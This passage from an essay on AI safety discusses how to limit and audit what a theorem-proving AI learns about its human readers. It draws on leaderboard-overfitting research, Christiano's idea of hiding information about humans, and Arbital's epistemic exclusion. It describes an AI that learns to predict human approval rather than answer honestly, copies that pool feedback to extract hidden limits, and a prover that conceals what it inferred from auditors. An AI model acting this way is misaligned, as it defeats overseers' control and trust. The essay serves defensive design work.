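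Machine learning competitions have the same problem in a form that is easier to study. Contestants submit predictions for a hidden set of test questions, see their scores on a public leaderboard, and try again. A contestant can submit random answers many times, keep the submissions that happen to score above average, and combine them by majority vote. The combination will score well because he has used his scores to learn about the test, even though he has learned nothing about the subject.

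*The Ladder* (2015) reports that, on an ordinary leaderboard, the gap between the score and the contestant's true performance can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. A hundred times as many submissions can make the gap ten times as large. Its proposed remedy shows a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard stays as it was. The largest possible error is then proportional to

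(log k / n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n the size of the hidden test. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by only about a quarter.

The remedy works because a contestant learns little from a submission that leaves the leaderboard unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves the result by counting the different histories of answers a contestant could see. Suppose a contestant submits 1,000 times and the leaderboard changes ten times. Recording which ten submissions changed it takes about 78 bits, and the new scores add a few dozen more. By comparison, 1,000 separate verdicts could carry up to 1,000 bits.

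In the real competition that *The Ladder* examined, contestants hadn't overfitted much, so ordinary use may leak much less than a deliberate attack. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that *The Ladder*'s remedy holds up well against many submissions but may be vulnerable to many accounts. Copies of a restricted AI that share what they learn would be the equivalent of many accounts. If designers must return verdicts, they should keep one record for all copies and report only clear improvements.

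### Coarse, padded and fixed values

Designers can give the system less information by rounding the limits. If each of the four limits has only four possible values, the total drops from 16 bits to 8, and the worst-case multiplier drops from 65,536 to 256. Rounding the memory limit loses almost nothing, because the research supports only a choice between three and four live items for most readers.

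Rounding reduces the information needed to specify the library much more. A theorem prover needs mathematics in any case, so the library only has to specify which parts readers know. If designers mark whole chapters instead of single concepts, choosing 30 chapters out of 100 takes about 85 bits, compared with 4,700 for the concept list. But some readers will then meet concepts they skipped or forgot, and will have to look them up.

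Padding means making the values wrong on purpose. Designers can safely pad the limits only by lowering them. A limit of three for readers who could manage four makes proofs longer but leaves them readable. It is best to use three for everybody. By Yudkowsky's rule about correlation, a limit that is the same for every reader carries no information about who is reading, though it still reveals something about people in general.

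Adding concepts to the library or removing them from it is less attractive. If designers add decoy concepts that readers don't know, the system will use them without explanation. If designers leave out concepts at random, the system will explain things readers already know.

Fixing the parameters once, before the system starts, closes the feedback channel. But designers need to revise the limits as they test readers. They can do most of the testing beforehand, on proofs from human authors. When they later have to change a limit, they can start a fresh copy of the system that receives only the new value. If a copy keeps learning through the change, and the limit tightens just after it has produced a certain proof, it can infer that a reader could not follow that proof.

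The strongest of these countermeasures is to keep the test in a filter or a rewriter, away from the prover, but this protection is easy to lose. If engineers feed accepted proofs back to the prover as examples or as starting points for the next problem, the prover gets feedback on which proofs pass the test. It can also get feedback when people ask for a second proof of a theorem because they couldn't follow the first.

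### Hiding information from a capable system

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a more ambitious form of secrecy in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worried that an AI system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly, since both would earn the same reward whenever people are right. A system with no information about people couldn't make that prediction, so it might learn to answer honestly.

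Christiano argued against relying on this. The system would still see things people have made and could learn from them which concepts come naturally to people. Training would also defeat the purpose, because a system that learns which answers people accept is learning how people see the world. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

His general objection was to "security through obscurity", a plan that works only while a fixed set of facts stays hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system. Cryptographers avoid this by designing codes that stay secure when the attacker knows everything except the key. Designers of a readability standard can likewise ask what would go wrong if the system knew every value. For proofs, not much would go wrong, because the proof checker would still work. The weak spot is the list of notations that people tend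 to misread, so a standard shouldn't depend on keeping that list secret.

A comment under Christiano's post explains why it is hard to check whether hiding has worked. The obvious method is to train a second program to extract the hidden facts from the first program's internal states, and train the first until the second fails. But the second program must not already contain the facts, or its success doesn't show that it got them from the first. If the hidden fact is a secret number, the developers can choose a new one at random each time, but they can't do this with "what humans are like", because they can't repeat the training in worlds where people are different.

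The thin model has an advantage here that seems to have gone unnoticed, which is that its limits are numbers designers can vary. They could train several provers, each alongside a filter with different limits, and test whether an auditing program can tell from a prover's internal states which filter it had. If the auditor does no better than guessing, that is some evidence that the provers haven't learned the limits, though a capable prover might have learned them and hidden it. The method can't detect what a prover has inferred about people from anything that was the same in every run.

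### Keeping a thin model thin

Even if designers give a system only a simple model of people, the system may add to it. To prevent this, they would need what Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes, a restriction that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality or lets it do so only with a restricted class of models. According to the entry, nobody has investigated how to build such a restriction so that a system would keep it when it reasons about and changes itself.

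This is difficult because facts are connected. Arbital gives the example of trying to build an AI that is very good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. Those contents affect your electricity bill and what you carry down the stairs, so a system that tries to predict these things will probably construct something that works as a model of the basement, even if it isn't officially one. The same problem arises in mathematics. To build a good mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime, designers would have to stop it from adding the digits, which shows that 333 is divisible by 9, and from multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1.

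A system that predicts which of its proofs people will accept could start from the four limits. If people still rejected some proofs that met all four, the system could add a fifth parameter to account for those rejections. Its designers would see only an unlabeled number, which might measure the reader's patience.

Arbital describes two broad ways to prevent this. One is an AI that can recognise when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to the permitted models. This has the same enforcement problem as any ban on modelling people. The other is an AI that can't improve itself and runs on algorithms its designers understand, with abilities they have chosen one by one. Its models are limited from the start, so the designers only have to keep it from building new models of people elsewhere. That is a smaller problem, but most current AI systems aren't built this way, because developers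 train them instead of choosing each ability.

Arbital also allows that a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice, which seems the most useful idea for a thin model. A system usually has a reason to extend its model of the reader only if doing so helps with its task. A theorem prover scored only on whether the proof checker accepts its work gains nothing by guessing at the reader's patience. If its score also depends on human approval, or if its task is to plan stations for a crowd, a better model of people improves its results, and training will push it towards one. The very capable system with its own goals that Shah warned about would also have a reason to model people, even if its task didn't require it.
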